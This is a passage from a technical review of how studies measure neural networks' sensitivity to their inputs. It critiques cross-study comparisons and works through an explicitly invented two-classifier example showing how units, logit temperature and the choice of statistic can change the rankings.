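The peak persists when the aggregation and inputs change, and two groups found it independently. However, neither group matched logit scales, and larger logits near the threshold could account for part of the peak. Gamba and colleagues also found a peak in the loss gradient, but a network that barely fits its training data has larger losses, which alone raise that gradient.

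The heights of the two groups' peaks are not comparable, because the labels, training schedules and aggregation differ, and the input scaling may too. If only the aggregation differed, some comparisons would still be possible, because on any set of inputs the mean is at most the RMS, and the RMS is at most the maximum. For example, if one model's RMS is higher than another's maximum on the same inputs, the first model is more sensitive by both RMS and maximum.

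Some comparisons within a single study also need care. Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks apply a ReLU to the output layer, so a class with a negative score contributes nothing to the Jacobian, whereas their convolutional networks end in a linear layer. An appendix compares ResNet50 and the vision transformer on the same 50,000 images, which avoids the problem of unequal samples, but it includes only one training run of the transformer.

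The values of S that Forouzesh and colleagues report can be compared only when the inputs have the same scale. They state that multiplying the inputs by α and dividing the outputs by α divides S by α⁴. For a network without biases and with the noise unchanged, the factor should be α², as their own formula for the loss also implies.

Jaca and colleagues take a norm above 1 to mean that a layer amplifies changes. For the feed-forward layers, however, they compute the Jacobian with respect to the normalized input, while the layer's output is added to the unnormalized residual stream. The normalization may already have shrunk a change in the stream, so a norm above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the layer amplifies it. Their measure, the squared Frobenius norm divided by width, is the mean *squared* stretch, so a value of 4 means that a typical change doubles in size.

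### Checking whether a ranking survives

The following numbers are invented. Two classifiers, P and Q, each have two classes and see the same five images. P's software divides pixel values by 0.25 and Q's by 0.5. The gradients are the lengths of each margin's gradient, in each model's own standardized units:

| Image | P: margin | P: gradient | Q: margin | Q: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
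| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

To convert to raw pixel units, divide P's gradients by 0.25 and Q's by 0.5. P's average margin is 6 and Q's is 2, so dividing P's logits by 3 matches them. For probabilities, multiply each gradient by p(1 − p), using the new margins. Each cell gives P first and then Q:

| Version | Mean | Median | Maximum |
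|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, own input units | 4.0, 3.8 | 3, 4 | 10, 5 |
| Margin, raw pixel units | 16, 7.6 | 12, 8 | 40, 10 |
| Margin, raw units, matched temperature | 5.3, 7.6 | 4, 8 | 13.3, 10 |
| Probabilities, raw units, matched temperature | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.84 | 3.1, 2.0 |

The first row compares values in different units, so it should not count. The second row still includes the difference in logit scale. In the last two rows, Q's median sensitivity is about twice P's, but P has the higher maximum. Q's mean is clearly higher for margins, but the means for probabilities are nearly equal because image 5 supplies 71% of P's total.

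The temperature is partly a matter of choice, so it helps to find the value at which the ranking changes. For margins in raw units, Q has the higher mean when P's temperature is above 16/7.6, or about 2.1, and the higher median when it is above 1.5. Matching either the average or the median margins gives a temperature of 3, so Q has the higher mean and median either way.

Dividing each margin by the norm of its gradient, which requires no temperature, leads to the same conclusion. The median distance to the decision boundary is 0.5 for P and 0.25 for Q, but the smallest distance is 0.04 for P and 0.1 for Q. On these five images, Q is more sensitive at a typical image, while P is more sensitive at its worst one.

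Five images are too few to show that this holds for other images. With matched temperatures, P's margin gradient is shorter than Q's by 2.3 on average, with a standard error of 1.4. With real models, one would recompute the last two rows on many resampled sets of images for each training seed, and count how often each ranking holds.
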